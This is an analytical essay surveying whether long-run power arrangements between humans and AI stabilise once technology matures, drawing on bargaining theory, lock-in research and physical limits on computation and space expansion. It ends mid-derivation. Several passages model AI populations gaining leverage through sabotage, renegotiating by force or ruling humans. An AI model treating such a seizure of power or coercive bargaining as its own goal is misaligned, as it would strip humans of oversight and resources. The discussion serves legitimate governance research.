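# Technological maturity and the stability of long-run arrangements between humans and AI

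## The question and the argument for eventual stability

Researchers in AI governance and the philosophy of the long-term future study whether arrangements between humans and AI can remain stable in the long run. An arrangement is a settled division of authority, rights and resources between humans and AI systems. Such a division is easy to upset while AI keeps improving, because terms that suited both sides at one level of capability may not suit them at the next. Some writers think these upsets will eventually stop at technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has capabilities close to the best that physics and engineering allow and so has nothing important left to invent. If new inventions are what keep upsetting the arrangement, it might become stable once they stop.

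### The parties and what they might settle on

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the two parties as populations. One is humans, and the other is every AI system in use at a given time, including copies and variants. A population's preferences are what its members reliably do, so attributing preferences to AI systems makes no claim about their inner life. Neither party has to be united. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is the people who control it.

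Four simple arrangements cover most of the possibilities. Humans may direct AI systems however capable these become. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects this because, in his view, humans set the systems' goals. AI systems may govern humans, well or badly. The two may share power under common rules, such as rules that let AI systems make contracts and hold property; Mohseni cites a proposal of this kind by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Or each may hold its own territory, which sounds odd on one planet but seems less strange if civilisation spreads to other star systems. Real cases could combine these arrangements. For example, an AI system might govern from day to day by enforcing a constitution that humans wrote. Whether this counts as human direction or AI rule probably depends on whether humans can still amend the constitution.

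Drift is movement from one arrangement to another over time. It can happen by agreement (humans grant AI systems the vote), by force (one side seizes what the other held), or by steps so small that nobody notices a change of regime. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and coauthors, whose work Mohseni also cites, worry about the small steps. They argue that states and economies have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and would stop serving those interests once automation ended that reliance. Humans could then keep every formal right but lose most of what those rights used to secure. A new president or a new tax is not drift if the same people could reverse it under the same rules.

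In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) call a feature of the world very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time, as judged by an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. Lock-in is instead an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. In one of their examples, independent groups launch colonising expeditions in different directions until coordination among them becomes permanently infeasible. This locks in the absence of a central authority, though almost everything else about those societies may keep changing.

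A singleton is a single decision-making body that no rival can challenge. Human direction, AI rule and shared power are all possible under a singleton. Separate territories usually imply several powers, unless a higher authority enforces the border. Under a singleton, no outsider can force a change, so the arrangement lasts as long as the singleton keeps its aims and control of its own agents. Where there are several powers, pressure from the others can also change the arrangement.

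In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could plausibly remove ageing, generational turnover, natural shocks and rulers' limited control over events as sources of instability. Competition between societies seems harder to remove, but he thinks it might end if the first developer of advanced AI gains the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers divide up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space turn out to be easier to defend than to attack.

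### Four premises

The argument for eventual stability uses the notion of relative power, meaning how well each party would do if the arrangement broke down and they fought or stopped cooperating. It runs:

1. The parties renegotiate an arrangement, or fight over it, when their relative power shifts.
2. Relative power shifts mainly because capabilities grow.
3. Capability growth must saturate.
4. No other cause of change is strong enough to take its place.

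So arrangements eventually stop changing. This conclusion does not specify when they will stop or which arrangement will then be in force.

The link between power and renegotiation comes from bargaining theory. A party accepts a deal only if it does at least as well as it would without one, so each side's fallback limits what the other can demand. When one side's fallback improves, it may reject terms it once accepted. Drawing on the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, Mohseni adds that there is little reason to believe a growing power's promise to keep the present deal once it could get a better one, so the side in decline may choose to fight early.

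Mohseni's model also shows how growing capability might move the fallbacks. Consider a case where an AI population does not care about humans, no longer needs anything from them, and has made resources ten times as productive in human hands. Humans then need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. In the model, a deal that gives them more than that tenth, and that the AI still prefers to no deal, exists only if the AI would lose more than a tenth of what it could produce with all resources if cooperation broke down. As the AI grows more capable, a given act of sabotage reduces its output by a smaller fraction, so the human position weakens even though humans have lost no ability. Mohseni assumes this link between capability and leverage rather than deriving it. If the link holds, it also seems that the predicted bargain would stop changing once every quantity in the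 model stopped changing, as might happen at maturity.

The historical support is weaker. Finnveden and colleagues mention agriculture, which packed people together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism to spread. These cases are good evidence that technology can reorder a society, but they don't establish that it is the main cause of shifts in power. Finnveden and colleagues also list invasion, the deaths of leaders and internal rebellion as separate reasons why governments have fallen.

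The saturation premise covers only know-how. It seems the safest of the premises, since a finite universe presumably offers a finite number of useful inventions, but two parties who both know everything worth knowing can still build at different speeds. One that settles a new star system every century grows stronger without inventing anything. The argument also needs accumulation to end, or some reason why accumulation would leave the ratio of power roughly unchanged.

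The argument depends mostly on the claim that no other cause of instability could take the place of capability growth. Some other causes do look weak. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the existential risk from natural disasters this century, and an AI civilisation with its own energy supply could survive most of those disasters. The evidence on ageing is less clear. They report the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than age, and a cure for ageing would add less stability than one might expect.

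Mohseni describes another way the arrangement could deteriorate, even if AI capabilities stayed constant. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than those that keep fewer, an AI population that cares about humans will continue to do so only while someone reliably penalizes the selfish variants.

### The two fullest statements

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the broadest case for stability in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable as it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. New technologies have often disrupted power structures. Once a society has invented every major technology, he writes, "this source of disruption would disappear", and disruption should slow well before then, as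 fewer ideas remain unexplored.

MacAskill, however, treats maturity as removing only one source of disruption and relies on other developments to deal with the rest. He expects rulers to be able to live indefinitely, enforce a constitution with AI systems, control the values of newly created beings, and keep their own beliefs from changing. Better forecasting would keep them from losing power by mistake. The threat from outsiders would end either because one group dominates the world or because territory becomes much easier to hold than to take.

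He also does not think that stability requires technological maturity. A world government able to hold power for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure another forty. Overall, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by only about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue about feasibility. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Given AGI, they think, an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military powers could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In one short passage they go further and suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default, without a lot of dedicated effort, under four conditions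 together:

- technological maturity, so that new technologies no longer shake things up;
- human immortality, which reduces drift from one generation to the next;
- the ability to align AGI systems with any goal, cheaply and stably;
- AI systems that are equally good at pursuing intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, whatever their final goals, so that no set of values tends to outcompete the others.

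They call this combination "not very unlikely" and introduce the whole thought with a "perhaps".

The conditions cover what powerful actors want but not how much wealth or influence each has. Tomasik raises this gap in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, in reply to a related argument that owners of capital would keep their share of the world as it grows. Some investments do better than others, wars destroy wealth unevenly, and coalitions form to take assets from whoever looks too strong. Influence could therefore shift even among agents whose goals never change.

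The alignment condition also makes it harder to treat humans and AI as two parties. If humans can give any AI system any goal, AI is hardly a separate party, and the remaining bargain is among humans. The conditions describe a world of independent AI only if the AI systems themselves have this ability and use it to build successors that share their goals.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a different argument for eventual stability, one that does not require technological maturity. Suppose that each year a society has some fixed chance of entering a state it will never leave. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability that the society is still outside such a state after 10,000 years is about 0.005%. The argument works only if such states exist and the yearly chance does not shrink towards zero. Tomasik uses the analogy of a golf ball that rolls around a course until it drops into a hole, but notes that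 the ball may never find a hole, or that something may knock it out again.

### The rival view

The opposing view is that competition, value drift and expansion keep changing arrangements after invention has ended. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi more or less reverses the maturity argument. Rapid technological change keeps altering which institutions succeed, so selection never has time to run its course at any one level of technology, but it does when change slows. Assadi's example of selection acting over thousands of years is the rise of farming. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers displaced foragers, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased and nobody had chosen the outcome. Assadi finds it hard to see what could prevent selection from determining the future in this way, except a world government, strong coordination among many powers,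 or a strong advantage for defenders.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long-lived agents would have long-lived values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software does not die but "consistently rots". He estimates that even a power that ruled everything descended from Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Tomasik adds that goals in digital minds are easier to edit than goals in brains, so the arrival of AGI might speed up drift unless someone works hard to prevent it. Expansion adds another pressure for change, because settlers who spend all their resources on copying themselves and claiming more space could gradually crowd out those who spend some on anything else.

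This gives less support to the idea of endless change than it first seems to. Assadi allows that competition might settle into an equilibrium that lasts indefinitely, in which a fixed set of practices stays dominant because no further revolution displaces it. Hanson also thinks that decentralised competition may eventually converge on the fittest values. Karnofsky usefully distinguishes three possibilities: rulers may lock in whatever they choose, competition may lead to a predictable outcome, or events may stay open. Tomasik's worries about drift come closest to the open-ended case, and he calls the prospects for lasting goal preservation very unclear.

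Much of the dispute is therefore about what determines the final arrangement and how long it takes to reach. The timing matters because, if selection needs ten thousand years after maturity to finish sorting institutions, every generation in between lives under an arrangement that is still changing.

### Stable, good and fair

An arrangement can be stable, good for humans, or fair without being the other two. It is easy to assume that a stable arrangement will be good for humans, and that one that is good for humans will be fair.

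Karnofsky regards lock-in as scary by default but grants that a lasting guarantee of human rights could be a good thing. MacAskill's Forethought essay gives a sharper example, a dictatorship that designs its citizens to approve of it. Such a regime would need no secret police, and an outsider could learn very little about whether it was good from its population's sincere approval. Safety is not reliable evidence that a regime is good either. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that cuts the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero but makes the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If survival without that government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95.

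"Good for humans" also needs a point of comparison. Mohseni uses life before AI, and stresses that bargaining doesn't guarantee anyone that much. It guarantees each side only its fallback, and the human fallback may be worse than the pre-AI world if humans would lose land, energy or materials in a breakdown. In that case, a deal can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

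Fairness is distinct from both. Suppose, in the same model, that AI makes resources a thousand times as productive in human hands. Humans would then need only 0.1% of all resources to match their old standard of living, so with 0.5% they would be better off than when they held everything. Whether they have been treated unfairly depends on what they were owed, and Mohseni notes that using a standard of fair division instead of the pre-AI baseline would change the verdict on some outcomes. A fair arrangement can also be unstable. An equal split agreed while humans and AI still need each other could seem fair to most people but collapse once the AI can manage without humans.

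## What technological maturity means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). A civilisation is technologically mature once its capabilities allow a level of economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Economic productivity is how much the civilisation can make from a given amount of matter, energy and time. Control over nature is how reliably it can bring about the physical outcomes it wants, such as deflecting an asteroid or curing a disease. A civilisation might be strong in one and weak in the other, for example if it had highly productive factories but no cure for ageing.

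The control over nature that comes with technological maturity includes control over minds. *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom's book about life after superintelligence goes well, describes human nature at maturity as "entirely malleable". This matters politically because a party that could edit what people want could get them to accept a new arrangement without a fight.

In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, hardware and software improve more slowly as they near their ceilings, so there is no obvious moment when technology becomes mature. Any date for maturity depends on how large a gap still counts as "close". For the argument about stability, a sensible test is whether closing the remaining gap would still noticeably shift relative power.

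The meaning of "technology" is less clear. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, includes any useful know-how that people can pass on, from tractors and sorting algorithms to double-entry bookkeeping and rules for running meetings. By this broad definition, a mature civilisation's institutions, as well as its machines, are close to the best possible. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* assumes that such a state is "desirable and stable", but Bostrom's 2013 paper doesn't. Its list of ways humanity could lose its future includes reaching a maturity with flaws that can't be fixed, and reaching a promising maturity that is later ruined.

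The wide reading, which counts institutions as well as engineering, makes stability at maturity more plausible, because the civilisation would know the best ways of keeping agreements. It also makes maturity itself less plausible, because there may be no limit to how much institutions can improve. The narrow reading, which counts only engineering, makes maturity more plausible but stability less so.

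### The completion conjecture

Bostrom expects something like maturity mainly because of his technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, a civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* page gives a stronger version, covering all capabilities that the laws of physics allow.

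If technological maturity means having every possible device, it is almost certainly unreachable. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while time and resources are finite, so even some fairly simple machines will never exist. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) models a technology as a set of distinct components from a finite stock. N components allow 2^N sets, so 300 components allow about 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Only some sets work, and a civilization could have all 300 components without knowing which sets those are.

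Sandberg calls this complaint uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation can do every significant thing, or could learn to if someone wanted it. Bostrom defends the conjecture by arguing that neglected capabilities get easier to obtain. Either they arrive by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding means the direct route takes only a tiny effort. Sandberg's example is Charles Babbage, who envisioned a mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the workmanship of Babbage's time would probably have sufficed. Electronic computers had supplied the capability long before. Accident seems to have had more influence over which device came first than over whether people would ever automate calculation.

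The conjecture could fail if some capability were too hard to reach. Bostrom thinks a long series of feasible steps would only cause delay, and that a real barrier would have to be something like an enormous system that tolerates no errors and can't be tested in parts. He adds that such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike to keep humanity near its present condition. This answers predictions of early stagnation well, but it gives the conjecture less support, because a single blocked route would refute the conjecture if it led to an important capability that had no substitute.

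Another criticism comes from path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones. A technology that arrives first may attract investment and users, set the standard and influence regulations, putting its rivals at a disadvantage. Sandberg takes the conjecture to deny that this matters in the long run, and notes that most research on path dependence covers fairly short periods of history. A critic could reply that the disadvantage compounds, because each generation of tools suits the branch that produced it. But an abandoned branch can become easier to explore in absolute terms even as it falls further behind. Given a million years and plentiful AI researchers, one curious group would be enough to explore it, so Bostrom's side seems stronger over that sort of period.

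The order in which technologies are invented could still determine who is in charge at technological maturity. Sandberg imagines a history in which space rockets came before nuclear weapons, so that people might have settled other worlds before anyone could devastate Earth. That history and ours could end with the same capabilities but differ in who survived and who owned what. The conjecture does not predict which arrangement a mature civilisation will have.

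### States that resemble maturity

A society can stop inventing well short of technological maturity and still look mature for a very long time, as some slow-changing societies of the past may have looked to their members. But unlike in a mature society, a group that resumed research might gain a decisive advantage, so the halt lasts only while every capable group refrains. Bostrom thinks this would be hard to achieve. Enough people would have to turn against research, somebody would have to stop every country and underground movement from pursuing it, and the policy would have to survive for tens of thousands of years. All this would have to happen without anything like mass mind control, which would itself transform the human condition.

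Technological maturity is also different from zero economic growth. An economy may stop growing because its population shrinks or its people save too little, even while research continues. A technologically mature civilisation could keep growing by building the same factories on new planets. Its total output would keep rising even as its output per unit of resources levelled off.

The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilisations by whether they use energy on the scale of a planet, a star or a galaxy. It measures how much energy a civilisation uses, not how advanced its technology is. A technologically mature civilisation that chose to stay on its home planet would rank below a less advanced one that surrounded its star with inefficient solar panels. The less advanced civilisation might well win a war between them because it would have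 far more energy. The Sun, for example, gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

Technology could reach maturity while science still had discoveries to make. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why humans have found no aliens, observes that thermodynamics and electromagnetism had huge effects on technology, whereas learning what dark matter consists of might lead to no new devices. Science could also be completed first, since knowing every law of nature is a bit like knowing the rules of chess, and someone who knows the rules still has most of the work of learning to play well ahead of them. Claims that either science or technology is nearly complete deserve some suspicion. *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?* (2008) notes that earlier claims of this kind were based on science's apparent successes, and the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly concluded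 in 1949 that computers had reached their limits.

### Knowing a design and building it

A civilisation has maturity of knowledge when it knows every important design, and maturity of deployment when it has built those designs wherever it can. Bostrom's definition seems closer to maturity of knowledge, because he says a civilisation may obtain a capability and never use it. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* discusses an extreme case from a novel by Karl Schroeder. The characters have a complete database of human technologies, but each community lives under "tech locks" that hold it to a level suited to its culture. One community, for example, can crossbreed maize but not splice genes.

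In a fight, each party could use what it has already built and what it could build in time. Suppose humans and an AI population know all the same designs and start with ten units of industry each. The AI population reinvests most of its output and doubles its industry every two years, while humans consume more of theirs and double their industry every three years. After twelve years the AI population has 640 units and humans have 160, a ratio of four to one, even though neither has invented anything new.

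Once both sides have reached maturity of knowledge, neither can grow faster than the other by having better technology. They may still grow at different speeds for other reasons, for example because they save different amounts, are closer to or further from cheap energy, or prefer to leave different amounts of land alone. News of a new design also takes at least 1,000 years to reach a settlement 1,000 light years away, so a scattered civilisation does not reach maturity of knowledge everywhere at once.

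The interval between the two kinds of maturity could therefore be very long. Research might finish early, while construction continues until the civilisation has claimed everything it can reach. During that time, capability measured by designs would have stopped growing, but the stock of factories and warships, which each side would bargain with, would still be increasing. An enforceable agreement on fixed shares could bring stability before construction ends.

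### Bans and laggards

Suppose a civilisation has every important capability except one class of weapon, which it has banned. If it knows the design and forbids only the building, it still counts as mature on Bostrom's account. If it also forbids the research and nobody knows the design, it would probably still count as mature by Sandberg's test, provided it could work out the design when needed. Counting it as mature is too lenient for questions of stability, because the first group to break the ban would gain an advantage over everyone else, which is the kind of shift that maturity was supposed to rule out.

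The arrangement's safety then depends on the ban. Sandberg reviews many attempts to restrict technologies and finds that restrictions can work when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body decides and enforces. The US government largely failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because code is easy to move. Nuclear controls have done better, partly because bombs need materials and processes that governments can restrict. None of the bans he reviews was fully effective. The losing side would badly want a weapon that could overturn the arrangement, so a ban would work only if the weapon needed conspicuous equipment or a singleton backed the ban, and the stability would come from enforcement.

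Ćirković suggests mapping the space of possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the dangerous ones and leave them undeveloped. Such a map might help, but someone who wanted to develop a dangerous technology anyway could also use it to find one.

The argument requires every party to have reached the highest level of capability it can reach, even if that level is lower for humans than for AI. Suppose AI systems know every important design and humans know half of them. The civilisation as a whole has the capabilities, so it seems to satisfy the definition. But humans might still catch up through study, purchase or theft, and each step would shift the balance of power between them and the AI systems.

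Bostrom's shorter 2009 chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, notes that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others would eventually become strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A singleton has no outside rival that could do this. *AGI and Lock-in* goes further and argues that new technology could stop being disruptive before maturity if one coalition already dominates and can make as many loyal AI agents as it likes. It is then implausible that any invention would let a previously powerless faction defeat that coalition.

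### Ideas without end

Mathematics will never run out of open questions. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and a machine could list them, they leave some arithmetical questions unsettled. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) similarly argues that even if a single consistent theory describes the universe, an investigator who keeps revising theories forever may never reach it, because new theories do not in general follow from old ones.

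This need not keep power shifting, however. A theorem changes relative power only if it lets someone do something better, and many such improvements have a limit. *GATE* notes that a fair share of standard algorithms already match proven lower bounds on how their running time grows with the size of the problem. For example, any method that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs roughly n log n comparisons in the worst case. Known methods achieve this, so no future method can beat them by more than a constant factor. An exception is that some problems have no fastest algorithm, as the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967, but he constructed those problems for the purpose and they have little practical use.

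Strategy is harder to fit into this account. Engineering has a ceiling partly because nature doesn't react. A solar panel that captures nearly all the energy it could will still do so next year, but a military plan may stop working once the enemy has studied it. Ćirković argues that technology must always be mappable, because engineers develop it in explicit steps from what they already have, and he contrasts it with the arts and the most abstract sciences. It isn't clear that strategy counts as technology in this sense.

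Game theory does provide a ceiling in one special case. When two players have a finite number of options and one's gain is always the other's loss, each has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. Once both play this way, neither can gain by being cleverer. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability.

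Relations between humans and AI are unlikely to be so simple, because both sides can gain or lose together and each may split into factions. Suppose three groups divide 100 units of resources by majority vote. The first two agree to take 50 each. The third then offers the first group 60, keeping 40, and the first accepts. The second, now with nothing, offers the third an even split. A majority can always replace the current division with another, even if nobody invents anything or grows stronger. Binding agreements could stop the cycle if the groups had a way to enforce them.

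Culture could be at least as changeable. Persuaders might never run out of new audiences, because minds change when they hear things and a mature civilisation could also redesign them. By contrast, if a mind never changed, some message of any given length would be the most persuasive to it, because the number of possible messages is finite. If a new creed won over the AI systems that run an army, the army would change sides with all its equipment intact. Enforcement could again provide stability. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could shield its AI systems from reasoning that might alter their values, even to the point of halting progress in philosophy.

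How much this weakens the argument depends on how far skill can make up for a lack of material. In chess, no player can save a lone king from a competent opponent with a king and queen. Similarly, if one party to a mature arrangement holds nearly all the industry and weapons, a new stratagem can do little for the other unless it wins over some of the stronger party's forces. If the parties are evenly matched, a small advantage in strategy or persuasion might decide the outcome. The argument is therefore weakest for balanced arrangements, including those in which humans and AI share power as equals. On the wide reading of technology, a civilisation whose strategies keep improving in ways that matter never reaches maturity. On the narrow reading it does, but its arrangements may go on changing through persuasion and shifting alliances after the last important machine has been invented.

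## Physical limits and how soon they could be reached

The idea of technological maturity assumes that physics limits what any civilisation can do. Several important limits have known values, including the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information, the most operations a kilogram of matter can perform in a second, the greatest speed at which anything can travel, and the size of the region that anyone setting out from Earth could ever reach. Current technology is enormously far from most of these limits. How long a civilisation would take to get near them depends largely on whether its economy doubles every few decades, as today's does, or every year.

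### Limits on computation

An AI system's ability to plan depends partly on how much computing it can afford, and energy is one of the costs. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit, the smallest unit of information, releases a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so a civilisation that used all of it to erase bits at room temperature could erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second.

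A colder computer would do more computing with the same energy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that the faint heat left over from the Big Bang sets the lowest temperature available without refrigeration. That temperature is now 2.7 kelvin, at which erasing a bit takes about 1/110 as much energy as at room temperature. It falls as the universe expands, and in about 500 billion years it will be a trillionth of what it is today. A civilisation that stored its energy until then could in principle do a trillion times as much computing with it. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may never work reliably in such cold, and notes that Charles Bennett, Hanson and Riedel have questioned the strategy. In any contest for power, a party that saved its fuel would also do less computing in the meantime, and might lose the fuel to a rival that hadn't waited.

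Landauer's limit applies only to erasing bits. A computer that kept enough information to undo each of its steps could in principle use less energy per step, though it would still have to erase bits whenever it corrected errors.

Energy also limits the speed of computation. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Computational capacity of the universe* that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). He had earlier applied this limit to a kilogram of matter in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). A kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules by Einstein's formula E = mc², so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd's imaginary "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, stores about 10^31 bits, and would look from outside like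 an object at a billion degrees.

Nobody expects to build such a computer. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, takes gravity into account and gets limits a thousand times lower for a computer that performs many operations at once, and a billion times lower for one that performs them in sequence. For a more realistic machine that stores its quantum bits in atomic nuclei, it gives a limit of about 10^40 operations a second. The best computer anyone can build may be far slower than that.

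These results support the claim that capability growth must saturate, at least for computing, but estimates of the limit differ by a factor of a thousand. A difference in computing that large could easily decide a war. The limits also imply that once both sides had the best possible computers, their computing power would depend on how much matter and energy each had, so a side with ten times as much of both could do about ten times as much computing.

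### The speed of light and the cosmic endowment

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance.

Ord calls the region inside that distance the affectable universe. Measured by where galaxies are now, it has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains around 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. About three more galaxies become unreachable each year.

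Slower ships would reach much less of the affectable universe. If ships can sustain a fraction F of the speed of light, they can cover a fraction F of its radius, and therefore F³ of its volume. At 10% of light speed, a civilisation could reach a thousandth of it, or about 20 million galaxies. At less than about 0.2% of light speed, the civilisation might never leave the Milky Way, because a ship starting from Earth's position could not escape the galaxy's gravity.

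It is less clear how much of the matter anyone could use. By Ord's figures, 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies. The rest could supply far more energy than it would as starlight, because stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. At that rate, the mass of Mercury would yield as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 140,000 years. So although the Sun's output is a natural stopping point for industry in the solar system, industry could exceed it.

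Ord's distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Observations fit this assumption to within about 10% on the usual measure, but don't rule out alternatives. If dark energy behaved differently enough, ships might be able to reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Under another alternative, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, ending every arrangement at a fixed date.

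### From today's energy use to the whole Sun

People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts. The Sun's output is 1.9 × 10^13 times as large, or about 44 doublings away. At 3% annual growth, energy use would double about every 23 years and match the Sun's output in about 1,000 years. If it doubled every year, it would take about 44 years. Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) has a similar calculation that starts from 12 terawatts and assumes 2.3% annual growth, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. At that rate, energy use would match the Sun's output in about 1,350 years.

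Only the early part of this growth could happen on Earth. After 13 doublings, energy use would be close to all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and waste heat would be a serious problem well before then. The remaining 31 doublings would have to happen mostly in space. There would also be little warning before the growth ended. If energy use doubled every year, a civilisation would be using only a thousandth of the Sun's output ten years before it used all of it.

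In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the physicist Damon Binder estimates that physical output would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades, if machines supplied all the labour. He bases this on the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. He assumes that AI able to do cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery it would need is fairly easy to build. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview from July 2026, Binder argues that this estimate would hold even under heavy regulation and that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. He also thinks competition would make it difficult for any one society to choose slow growth.

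The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the EA Forum replied that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This seems fair, because input-output tables describe the factories, mines and power stations of today's economy. They are reasonable evidence about the first few doublings, when a new factory looks much like an old one, but much weaker evidence about the thirtieth, when industry would be over a billion times as large and mostly off the planet.

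Other forecasts are faster still. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss three phases of growth, in which AI systems first direct human workers, then autonomous machines build copies of themselves, and finally factories place matter with atomic precision. They also discuss a case for output doubling every week and the limits natural resources would impose. A reader's comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper, suggests a biological route, since fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days without a global supply chain. The flies show that matter can copy itself quickly, but they start from food that other organisms have already made.

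If output doubled every week until it reached the Sun's full power, the 44 doublings would take about ten months. That rate looks too fast for the later stages, because equipment has to travel between planets and into new orbits, and Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun. Weekly doubling seems more plausible as a brief phase on Earth than as a rate sustained throughout.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe one way of making the climb in detail. Machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The energy from the panels lifts material into space, where factories turn it into more collectors, which beam energy back to the planet so that the digging speeds up. The calculation makes five main assumptions:

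- the collectors deliver a third of the solar energy they receive;
- a tenth of that energy goes into launching material;
- half of Mercury is suitable for making collectors;
- each batch takes five years to process and put in place;
- machines do all the work.

On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

One square kilometre of panels would need about 55 doublings to cover a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance. Doing this in 31 years means one doubling about every seven months, which is faster than Binder's estimate but of the same order. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because Armstrong and Sandberg model an industry that makes one simple product, while Binder's economy has to make everything. Many of the details have little effect on Armstrong and Sandberg's result. Once machines can use new collectors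 to build more collectors, halving the efficiency delays completion but doesn't change the overall result. The result does depend on full automation being possible, which the paper assumes.

Small leads would matter a lot during this period. If industry doubled every year, a party that started two years before its rival would have four times as much industry.

### Why growth must slow afterwards

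A civilisation that doubled its energy use every year would struggle to continue once it was using the Sun's entire output. The next doubling would require the output of a second Sun-like star within a year, but the nearest other star is more than four light years away. The civilisation could keep doubling for a while if it learned to extract energy from matter faster than the Sun does. Otherwise, its growth would depend on how quickly its ships could reach new stars.

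*This Can't Go On* (Karnofsky, 2021) reaches the same conclusion with a more general calculation. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10^70 times as large as it is today. The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and no ship could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within about 20. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2020) quotes a version by Hanson in which the economy doubles every fifteen years. After ten thousand years, each atom within a million light years would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

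In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky reports some readers' objection that creativity could keep making life better without using more material. The objection has some force against a limit on economic value, because value depends on what people want as well as how much material they have. A new symphony may be worth more than an old one while using the same orchestra. The objection has much less force against a limit on relative power, because a party's ability to defend itself depends heavily on physical output, which better art would not replace.

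The rate of slowing follows from simple geometry. Suppose a civilisation settles space in every direction at a fixed speed v. After t years, its territory is a sphere with radius vt and volume (4/3)πv³t³. In the following year, it adds about 4πv³t². Dividing the addition by the existing volume gives a growth rate of

3/t per year.

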